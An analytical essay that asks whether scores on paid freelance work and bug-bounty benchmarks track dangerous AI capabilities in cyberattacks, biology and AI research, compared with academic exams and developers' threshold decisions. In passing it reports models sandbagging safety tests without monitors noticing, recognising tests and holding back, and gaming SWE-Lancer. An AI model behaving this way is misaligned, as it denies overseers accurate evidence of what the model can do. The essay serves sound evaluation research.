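Unlike a price index, autoflation can't fall as testers add agents, because it uses the cheapest success so far on each project. Some of the rise can come from luck. If ten agents each had an independent 2.5 percent chance of completing any project, together they would complete about 22 percent of the projects. Autoflation could then approach 22 percent if the agents were cheap to run, even though none of them was better than Manus. Real agents tend to succeed on the same projects, so the effect would be smaller, but it grows with every agent added.

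No client could get the full saving, because autoflation is calculated as if the client knew in advance which agent would succeed. A real client also pays for failed attempts, which can cost a lot. Suppose Fable 5's 38 successes account for 15.8 percent of RLI's total price, or about $22,750, and it spends its full $150 budget on every attempt.

| What the calculation includes | Change in the cost of all 240 projects |
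|---|---|
| Successful attempts only, as in autoflation | About −12% |
| All 240 attempts | About +9% |
| All 240 attempts, plus 11.4 minutes of checking each at $60 an hour | About +11% |

Trying Fable 5 on every project would therefore raise the total cost of the set, even though autoflation would show a saving. If Fable 5 cost less than about $83 per project on average, the client would save money even after paying for the checks.

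The basket contains none of the new kinds of work that clients now post on Upwork, such as chatbot projects and combined jobs, so autoflation can't show whether companies spend their savings on hiring people for something else. Autoflation is a reasonable measure of how cheaply existing agents could have produced a particular set of old projects, if somebody had known which agent to choose.

### Agents with live clients

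Neither a benchmark nor a count of job posts shows what happens when an agent works for a real client. In March 2024, the American start-up Cognition seemed to offer an example when it introduced its coding agent, Devin. One of its videos showed Devin working on an Upwork job that involved running an existing computer-vision model to detect road damage.

Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, disputed the video the following month. He pointed out that the client had asked for instructions for setting up the model on a rented Amazon server, which Devin did not provide. Some of the errors that Devin fixed were in code it had written, and the video did not show anyone paying for the work. Even if Devin had done the job flawlessly, a success rate cannot be estimated from a single job that the company picked.

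A more informative trial could recruit clients who are already about to hire a freelancer and, with their permission, give the same brief to an agent. Each client would then decide separately whether each deliverable was worth paying for, without knowing which was the agent's. This would replace the imagined "reasonable client" with a real one and measure how often the freelancer's work passes. About 200 jobs would be enough to measure a success rate near 16 percent to within 5 points. Running the agent on all of them at Fable 5's maximum budget would cost $30,000.

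The clients who volunteered might be unusually interested in AI, and they would still have a freelancer's version to fall back on. To find out whether agents could win and keep work, researchers would have to let them bid openly for jobs and answer clients' questions, then record revisions, refunds and repeat orders. They would also have to compensate clients whose projects failed. Some clients would refuse to hire an AI at any price, so people would keep those jobs however well the agent scored.

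## Do scores on paid work track dangerous capabilities better than academic tests do?

An agent that can finish a freelance project alone might also be able to carry out a cyberattack alone. If the two abilities rise together, scores on a benchmark such as RLI could warn of danger, perhaps earlier than exam-style tests of knowledge would. RLI scores have been a poor warning so far, since they were still close to zero when OpenAI's models reached the company's first danger threshold in biology, and then in cybersecurity. The argument for using paid work is stronger for AI research, where the threshold refers to human labor, but the evidence there is thin.

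### The thresholds

AI developers define capability thresholds in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if a model reaches the Critical threshold.

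| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with lab equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
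| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

These definitions describe what a model could do in the world, so whether a model meets them can't be determined from a single test score. OpenAI tests the relevant skills, sets an "indicative threshold" for some of the tests, and has a group of its leaders weigh the results. It chose the thresholds for four of its newer biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it describes setting them as difficult.

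A threshold decision also comes after the model has gained the ability. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra's abilities may have changed little between those dates, but OpenAI had more evidence about them.

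The framework is due to change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a broader approach covering training as well as release. Three months later, its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted tests into High and Critical.

Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one, so Anthropic can declare it met before any existing model can produce the speed-up.

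### What would count as tracking?

A test score can track a dangerous capability in two ways. It can rise before or as a model crosses the threshold for that capability, which would make it a useful warning. It can also rank models in the same order as direct tests of the capability, which would let testers use it as a cheaper substitute.

A rise in scores counts as a warning only if it is too large for chance to explain. The best agent in RLI's first round completed 6 of 240 projects. A later agent would have to complete about 15 or 16 before luck in the choice of projects became an unlikely explanation. No published result reached that level until mid-2026, when GPT-5.5 completed 15.

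Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so any two abilities will probably look related over a few years. Someone who knew only the models' release dates could rank them fairly well on hacking, freelance illustration or school mathematics. Scores on paid work are therefore informative about danger only if they help predict which of two models of about the same age is more dangerous.

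When there are few models, two tests can rank them in the same order by coincidence. Two unrelated tests will agree on the order of three models one time in six, and of five models one time in 120. The comparison must also use exactly the same models on both tests. Fable 5, which holds RLI's highest published score from July 2026, is a different model from Fable 5.2, and GPT-6 Astra is different from GPT-6.2 Astra.

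### Why paid work might give a better warning

Serious attacks take long stretches of independent work, which an exam question does not test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's own trials, in which Astra attacked a widely used web browser with no advice from the experts supervising it. It had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

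RLI projects resemble this in some ways. The agent gets a goal, some files and up to 24 hours, and has to plan the work, use unfamiliar software and notice its own mistakes. OpenAI studies "long-range autonomy," the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, because it could make other dangers worse. In late 2025 the company linked a jump in its models' hacking skills to their ability to work alone for longer, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

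RLI may not measure endurance very well. Agents do about as well on its long projects as on its short ones, so a low score may reflect weak drawing or music skills more than an inability to keep working.

Models also approach the maximum score on academic tests sooner. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues (2025), who created it, reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set in January 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in November 2026. Once leading models all score above 90 percent, the exam will hardly distinguish between them. The top score on RLI was 15.8 percent in July 2026, which leaves far more room for improvement.

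Models also reach the top of the scale on direct tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has retired two of its older hacking tests because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score, and Astra scored 100 percent on one of the replacements even at its lowest reasoning setting. RLI had the opposite problem in 2025, when scores were so low that it could not distinguish between the leading models either.

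Scores on paid work might also help expose models that hide what they can do, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. When its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Failing a hacking test would help such a model appear harmless more than failing a freelance programming job would. If a model did very well on paid software work and strangely badly on hacking, testers would therefore have reason to investigate. This check would work only if the two abilities normally rise together, which is the point in question.

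### SWE-Lancer in OpenAI's safety tests

OpenAI once put the idea into practice with o3 and o4-mini, which it released in April 2025 as the first models under its current framework. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its report on their safety, includes a section on SWE-Lancer and concludes that neither model reached the High threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

Of these three, AI self-improvement is the closest to what a test of freelance programming measures. Such a test is most useful for ruling the danger out, because a model that cannot fix ordinary bugs in an expense-management app is unlikely to be as helpful as a mid-career research engineer. A high score would show much less, because AI research also involves designing experiments and interpreting the results. A high score would also be hard to trust as long as an agent can get 100 percent on SWE-Lancer without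 resolving a task, which Zhu and colleagues found to be possible.

By September 2026, SWE-Lancer was no longer among the tests of AI self-improvement. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra with a set of five that it had introduced for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

- finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model
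- improving an existing model with further training
- solving machine-learning competition problems

OpenAI explains that its older tests either had scores nearing the maximum or contained unsolvable problems. It gives one example of each fault, and neither is SWE-Lancer.

The bug-finding test keeps the main advantage of commissioned work, which is that somebody needed the job done. It consists of 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to 32 bugs, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 63 to 88 percent. But every bug comes from the kind of work the threshold describes, so OpenAI needs fewer assumptions to reach a decision from this score than from a score on a freelance app.

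OpenAI has used other coding benchmarks in the same way. When it stopped using SWE-bench Verified because models had memorized parts of it, OpenAI said that tracking and forecasting progress in software engineering was an important part of its framework.

### Why it might not

RLI contains almost none of the work that the thresholds cover. Its jobs are mostly visual and audio projects. Network administration was among the categories lost during collection, and people don't hire Upwork freelancers to do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. An agent can therefore become much better or worse at this kind of work without its RLI score changing.

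The score can also change without any change in the danger. About a quarter of RLI's projects are video or 3D modeling. If a company gave its agent a better video generator, the automation rate could rise by several points, but the agent would be no better at breaking into a network. An agent that was excellent at hacking but could not draw would get a low score and look harmless.

Paid work also requires a level of reliability that an attacker may not need. RLI's agents get only one submission, but a hacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

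1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail 19 of every 20 clients, but it would have a 92 percent chance of breaking in at least once in 50 independent attempts.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found the same difference on a smaller scale. Across ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once in nine but had an average success rate of 59 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once in six, with an average of 27 percent. Sol looks fairly capable if judged by how many scenarios it ever completed, but rather unreliable if judged by its average success rate, which a paid-work score more closely resembles.

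This argument is weaker outside cybersecurity. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, although repeated failures may alert the target. In biology, each attempt can take weeks of laboratory work, and someone with little training may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one. Reliable advice therefore matters to that person much as it does to a client.

### The dated record

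The timeline below puts RLI scores, other tests and threshold decisions side by side. The hacking scores that Axios reported come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The network results come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that builds simulated company networks for models to attack.

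| Date | RLI | Other tests | Threshold decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Humanity's Last Exam: best score 8% | |
| April 2025 | | | o3 and o4-mini: below High in all three categories |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: 1.3% (published in October) | | ChatGPT agent: High in biology |
| August 2025 | GPT-5: 1.7% (published in October) | GPT-5: 27% on capture-the-flag | |
| November 2025 | | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 76% on capture-the-flag | |
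| February 2026 | Opus 4.6: 4.2%, the best at the time | SWE-bench Verified: best score 80.9% | First OpenAI model treated as High in cybersecurity |
| April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview is the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5: 6.25%; Opus 4.8: 8.3%; Fable 5: 15.8% | | |
| September 2026 | | | GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | | Humanity's Last Exam: 74.2% for Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra: High in AI self-improvement; Anthropic: AI-research threshold met |
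| December 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the institute's hardest network | |

ChatGPT agent is the only product in the table with both an RLI score and a threshold decision, and its score did not indicate that it would reach the High threshold in biology. It completed only 3 of RLI's 240 projects, fewer than several other agents, yet OpenAI considered it capable enough to need safeguards against biological weapons.

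RLI scores also failed to reflect the rise in hacking skill in late 2025. The capture-the-flag score of OpenAI's models nearly tripled between GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, reaching 76 percent. The next OpenAI model with an RLI score is GPT-5.2, which the Center for AI Safety lists at 2.5 percent, or six projects, two more than GPT-5 completed. GPT-5.2 is a different model from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it is newer, and OpenAI's models are unlikely to have lost the skill in between.

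SWE-bench Verified, which is neither paid work nor an academic exam, did little better. By February 2026, agents had solved nearly all of its solvable tasks but had completed very few of RLI's, so neither benchmark could show the change seen in the hacking exercises.

The Critical decision in September 2026 fits RLI better, because the top RLI score had jumped to 15.8 percent two months earlier. This is weak evidence, though, because it is a single case and nearly every measure of AI was rising. The jump came from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, while OpenAI made the decision about its own Astra. OpenAI's best RLI score at the time was GPT-5.5's 6.25 percent. Part of the jump may also have come from better test conditions.

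The two results for Humanity's Last Exam are no better as evidence of timing. The score rose enormously while models crossed every threshold in the table after April 2025, but the results do not show whether it rose before any particular threshold was crossed. The conditions also differed, because Fable 5.2 used tools.

There is even less evidence on whether RLI and direct hacking tests rank models in the same order, because GPT-5 is the only model in the table with results on both. RLI is meant to measure automation, while OpenAI tests for danger, so their published results cover mostly different models.

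Testing whether scores on paid work track dangerous capabilities better than academic scores do would not be very expensive. At the current limits of $50 to $150 per project, running ten models on RLI would cost between $120,000 and $360,000, plus the cost of the judges. Testers would also run the models on Humanity's Last Exam and on tests of hacking, biology and AI research, using the same tools throughout. With ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Choosing models released within a few months of each other would keep release dates from automatically producing a high correlation.

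### Do all benchmarks measure the same thing?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a general factor. A similar model for AI would write the score of model i on test j as

scoreᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼgᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here g is the model's general ability, a is the test's baseline, b is how strongly the test depends on general ability, and u is everything else, including specific skills and luck. If g accounts for most of the differences between models, scores on paid work, exams and tests of dangerous capabilities will rise together, and an expensive paid-work score would add little to what a cheap exam already shows.

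Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed the benchmark scores of about 100 public language models and found that a small number of underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences. They could also predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents from simpler tests without agents. The models were much weaker than today's, and the study did not cover commissioned freelance work, but it still gives a reason to doubt that agent tests always measure something that exams miss.

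How much a paid-work score adds can be measured with a partial correlation, which compares paid work W with danger D after removing what the exam E already explains:

r(W,D given E) = [r(W,D) − r(W,E) × r(D,E)] / √{[1 − r(W,E)²] × [1 − r(D,E)²]}

In an invented example, suppose that exam scores have a correlation of 0.9 with both paid-work scores and dangerous capabilities, and that paid-work scores have a correlation of 0.85 with dangerous capabilities. The partial correlation between paid-work scores and dangerous capabilities, controlling for exam scores, is only 0.21. Paid-work scores therefore explain about 4 percent of the variance in dangerous capabilities that the exam leaves unexplained. A study that reported only the 0.85 would be very misleading, because it would make paid-work scores look like they add much more information than they do.

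A general factor can also describe the scores of a hundred models well and still fail to predict what changes from one leading model to the next. The hundred include small, weak models that do badly on everything, which makes scores on all the tests correlate. Results published by OpenAI show that the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was much less uniform across tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
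|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | | |
| Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Escaping from restricted software environments | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how a program works without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| **Biology** | | |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Predicting how changes to a protein affect its function (1 is perfect) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
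| Picking the protein design that binds its target | 7.6% | 0.0% |

Astra was far better at hacking than Sol, but its biology results were mixed. The protein-binding test had a known fault: the name of a setting in the test environment revealed how many designs would bind. OpenAI has retired it. Even without that test, no single score could describe both changes. A score that jumped with Astra would have reflected the gain in hacking but raised a false alarm about biology, while a flat score would have matched the biology results but missed the gain in hacking. This applies to RLI, Humanity's Last Exam and any average of the two.

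### Cyberattack

Testers can measure hacking ability directly, so they have little need for a proxy. They can build networks, hide text in them and count how often a model finds it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK institute's small test network. By December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both compromised its hardest network in every completed run without human help, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed.

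The conditions favored the models because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although OpenAI reports that its own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. None of this changes the ranking of Sol and Astra, which is the same in all the direct cyber tests.

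Direct tests have the same validity problems as paid work, and testers have to keep repairing the tests. In one test made from known flaws in a browser's code, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then broke in using a different, later flaw recalled from its training data. OpenAI judged that memory might have inflated the result and built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

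SWE-Lancer is probably the paid-work benchmark closest to hacking, because both involve reading and changing unfamiliar code. Running Sol and Astra on a repaired version could test whether its scores track hacking ability. If Astra's large lead in hacking came with only a small lead on Expensify's bugs, even paid programming would be a poor guide.

### Biological weapons

Scores on freelance work are least useful in biology. The High threshold concerns whether a model can give a beginner expert help, which depends on knowledge and on advice about laboratory work. A virology exam is closer to this than any job in RLI. Several of the tests that the nonprofit SecureBio ran on Astra are also sets of questions, so academic tests and tests of dangerous capabilities are hard to separate in this field.

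Not all academic tests track dangerous capabilities well. A general exam covers many subjects, so a model can gain dozens of points by improving at mathematics without getting any better at questions about viruses. Even a biology exam measures only part of the danger, since answering a question about a procedure is easier than guiding a beginner through it.

RLI most resembles the use of biological software over many steps, and SecureBio did find improvement there. When it asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, GPT-6 Astra reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for Sol. A benchmark of commissioned jobs in computational biology might track this ability fairly well, but RLI has too few such jobs to do so.

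Progress in biology again differed from progress in other fields with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. In the same month, OpenAI decided that the model had crossed the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Someone tracking only general progress would have expected biological capability to rise too.

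The flat results call for caution. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI developers' safety reports, worries that models increasingly recognize tests and may hold back on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor. This is not evidence that the model underperformed in biology, but it would make a high score on related, harmless work worth comparing with its score on the danger test.

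### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement resembles a claim about paid work because it compares the model with a research engineer, much as RLI compares an agent with a freelancer. An exam score doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody knows what score would correspond to an engineer's ability. A test built from real research jobs could measure that ability much more directly.

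However, the existing paid-work benchmarks do not consist of research jobs. An agent that improves at animation and floor plans from one version to the next may not be improving at designing experiments. OpenAI's decisions suggest that the ability to do AI research is quite specific. GPT-5.6 Sol was already High in cybersecurity and biology, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* places it below High in AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and still fell short of High in AI research. In November, as Mowshowitz reports from OpenAI's assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra passed that threshold and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not, although the two had the same ratings in the other categories.

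Comparing Astra and Sol on RLI would be a good test of whether performance on paid work tracks research ability. If Astra did much better on the freelance projects, that would only weakly support the idea, because a larger model usually beats a cheaper one at most things. A tie would be more informative, since it would show that a model can cross the threshold without any visible gain on paid work.

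Anthropic's decision is harder to use as a test. In an amended filing for its planned share sale in November 2026, the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Fable 5 had set RLI's record four months earlier, which is the order we would expect if RLI scores gave good warning. But the decision was partly a forecast, which no existing model's score can confirm.

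A few days earlier, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) had used the company's internal data to estimate the speed-up itself. By its estimate, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

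A doubling is well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical, even allowing for the different companies and starting periods. It is also a different kind of evidence from a benchmark. METR was estimating how fast a laboratory progresses, which depends on its computing power and its researchers as well as on its agents. An agent could do half of the research jobs without doubling the pace if the other half still had to wait for people or for experiments to finish. If an agent instantly and freely did a share x of work that had to happen one step after another, the pace would rise by a factor of

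1 / (1 − x)

To double it, x would have to be 50 percent, and to increase it fivefold, x would have to be 80 percent. An automation rate measured on research jobs could be used as an estimate of x only if each job were weighted by how long it holds up the rest of the work. Neither RLI's automation rate nor a payment-weighted score comes close to measuring that delay.

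## What happens when dangerous skills are themselves scored in money?

Many companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders who find security flaws in their software. A researcher who finds a flaw sends in a report explaining where it is and how to reproduce it. The company's staff check the report, which can take weeks or months of messages, and pay if they accept it. Some programs also pay for the repair.

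Bug bounty hunting is much closer to a dangerous capability than design or data work is. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in a popular program has done the main part of a bounty hunter's job and an early part of an attacker's. A score on bounties therefore needs much less supporting evidence than a score on floor plans to serve as a warning.

### Forty real bounties

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested eight agents on 40 bounties from 25 open-source systems, with prices from $10 to $30,485. They built three tasks from each bounty:

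- **Detect:** find a flaw in the system without being told where it is, and write a program that demonstrates it.
- **Exploit:** write a working demonstration of a flaw, given the original report.
- **Patch:** repair the flaw without breaking the software.

Programs graded all three. A demonstration generally had to work on the flawed version of the software and fail on a repaired version. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

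| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% ($3,720) | 47.5% | 90% ($14,152) |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% ($2,400) | 32.5% | 90% ($14,422) |
| Claude Code | 5% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% ($13,862) |
| Custom scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 60% ($11,285) |
| Custom scaffold with GPT-4.1 | 0% ($0) | 55% | 50% ($4,420) |

The Exploit task has no dollar figures because bounty programs don't pay for it separately. It corresponds to the work a company's staff do when they check a report. It is the task most like an attack, so the dollar totals leave out the most dangerous of the three skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at Exploit but ranked fifth of the eight agents in Detect earnings and fourth in Patch earnings.

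A single bounty can dominate these totals. Claude 3.7 repaired 24 flaws and GPT-4.1 repaired 20, but Claude's repairs were worth two and a half times as much. The most valuable repair was worth $7,621, more than all of GPT-4.1's repairs combined, and probably explains most of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the agents completed $69,508 worth of Patch tasks. That figure counts a bounty once for every agent that solved it. A company would pay each bounty only once, which brings the total down to $14,794. The Codex agents refused 11 to 14 percent of the time on safety grounds, so their earnings partly reflect willingness rather than skill.

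### What sets the price of a bounty

Companies usually pay more for more serious flaws, but the payment also depends on their budgets and rules. Three of BountyBench's bounties came from the Internet Bug Bounty, which gives 80 percent of each bounty to the person who reports the flaw and 20 percent to the project that fixes it. Under this rule, a repair earns a quarter as much as the report, however long it takes.

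Companies can also change their prices suddenly. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), while Intel has stopped paying for flaws (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*). A critical flaw that could recently earn $100,000 at Intel would now earn nothing, though it would be just as dangerous.

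AI has caused some of these changes. Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source program after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). GitHub responded to a similar surge by splitting its program into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

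The dollars-earned metric does not account for the time spent reading invalid reports. Codex CLI with o3 succeeded on 5 of the 40 Detect tasks. If it had filed a report after every task, a company might have had to read 35 worthless reports to get 5 good ones. An agent could therefore earn money on BountyBench and still be unwelcome in a real bounty program.

### Simulated theft from smart contracts

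A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically. The code and balances are public, so researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood before a real theft, let an agent attack the copy, and measure how much it would have stolen. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method in a research project with Anthropic. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

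Ten models, given eight attempts per contract, together broke into 207 of the 405 and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of the models had probably trained on public accounts of these thefts, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke into 19 of 34 such contracts, worth up to $4.6 million.

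On the newer contracts, the success rate rose from 2 to 56 percent in a year, a factor of 28, while the amount stolen in simulation rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, a factor of 920. Two of the 19 contracts account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. Without them, the final amount would be about $370,000, or 74 times the starting figure.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few large thefts dominate the total. They still prefer dollars to success rates because attackers care about how much they can steal, not how difficult the flaw is. Dollars can also show differences in skill that a success rate misses. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, but a success rate would count each as one success.

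The amount stolen from a contract depends mostly on how much money it held and little on the agent's skill. The researchers compared the amounts stolen with several measures of code complexity and found almost no correlation. An agent that breaks into a simple contract holding $100 million therefore gets far more credit than one that breaks into a difficult contract holding $10,000.

### The 2026 successors

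Anthropic updated the test in May 2026 with 12 thefts from that year. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview broke into all 12 contracts and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. Much of the difference came from two contracts that most of the other models could not exploit. The two tests used different contracts holding different amounts of money, so the rise from $4.6 million to $35 million does not mean that models became nearly eight times as capable.

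In *CyberChainBench*, a larger successor, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real incidents and used 200 of them to test exploitation. They told each agent the type and location of the flaw and gave it 30 minutes. For each case, they calculated the agent's simulated profit as a share of the real attacker's, capped at 100 percent, and then averaged the shares. This average gives every case equal weight and can be compared with the results in dollars.

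| Model | Average share of the attacker's profit | Total simulated profit | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | $35.0 million | $0.70 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took almost the same average share of the available money, but GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much in total. GLM-5.1 also took more in total than GPT-5.4, despite a much lower average share. The average share is the better guide to skill because it rises when a model takes more of the available money, but the richest contracts don't determine the ranking.

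The amounts stolen in the full set of 541 incidents are even more uneven than RLI's prices. The median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. One theft of $513 million makes up nearly half of the $1.1 billion total, which puts the effective sample size below five.

### Familiar flaws and generous conditions

Bounty reports and accounts of blockchain thefts are often public, so a model's training data may have included a description of the flaw it is tested on. On CyberChainBench, models were 12 to 16 percentage points worse at identifying flaws in incidents from 2025 onward than in older ones, but only 2 to 6 points worse at exploiting or repairing them. Memory seems to help more with recognizing a flaw than with writing working code to exploit or repair it.

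The effect of memory could be larger than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues assume that every incident from 2025 onward happened after all the models' training cutoffs. But Xiao and colleagues put the cutoff of Opus 4.5 at June 2025, and CyberChainBench tested the newer Opus 4.7. Some of these incidents may therefore have been in the training data.

Memorization probably mattered less on BountyBench. The eight agents earned $9,700 on Detect, about $7,920 of it from flaws disclosed after the relevant model's training cutoff. In 49 runs, an agent named the flaw's correct public identification number. Only three of those runs succeeded, and in all three the agent had been given the number.

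Test conditions can matter more than memory. EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners, reported that the best agent exploited 72.2 percent of a curated set of smart-contract flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. None of the 110 runs made a profit, although the best agent in a separate detection test identified 65 percent of the flaws.

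This seems to contradict SCONE-bench, where the older Opus 4.5 broke into 13 of 20 new contracts. But the two tests used different thefts, and SCONE-bench gave agents more help: eight attempts, the contract's source code and a million units of the blockchain's currency to start with. Peng and colleagues made agents collect more of what they needed on their own. Their result also predates Mythos Preview's success on all 12 contracts, so it is not evidence that today's agents can't carry out such thefts.

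One clear advantage of using real thefts is that the flaws have already been shown to be exploitable. EVMbench instead took its flaws from audit reports, and a review by the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found at least four "high severity" ones that attackers could not exploit in practice.

### Payment, theft and harm

The amount a company pays for a bug report, the amount a thief could take and the harm to the victims can be very different. The Lunary platform for AI developers, one of the systems in BountyBench, had a flaw that let a user delete another customer's project. Someone who exploited it might gain nothing, while the customer could lose months of work. The payment for reporting it depended on the bounty program's rules.

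Thieves can also destroy much more value than they take. White's *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* describes an attacker who made about $2.25 million from tokens nominally worth considerably more. The attacker also created new tokens without authorization. This brought in little money but crashed the tokens' prices, so people who still held them lost money that the attacker never received.

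In other cases, the harm is smaller than the amount that could have been stolen. Xiao and colleagues' agents found a new flaw that could have earned an attacker about $2,500 in October 2025, or nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. An anonymous outsider recovered the money and returned it to the owners before anyone stole it.

Xiao and colleagues call their $4.6 million figure a "concrete lower bound" on the economic harm that AI could enable. This is too strong, because the agents attacked only contracts that the researchers already knew to be vulnerable. A real attacker would have to find those contracts among millions of others and reach them before anyone else. The researchers acknowledge that, for this reason, they could not calculate the profit from such attacks.

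### What a successful attack costs

To estimate profit, the researchers ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two new ones worth $3,694 in total, and running it cost $3,476. If each attempt costs c and a share s of attempts succeed, then

cost per success = c / s

GPT-5 succeeded twice in 2,849 attempts at $1.22 each, a cost of $1,738 per success. Two successes are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95 percent range is wide, from about $480 to $14,000. The profit of $218 is even less certain, since a small change in either flaw's value could have turned it into a loss.

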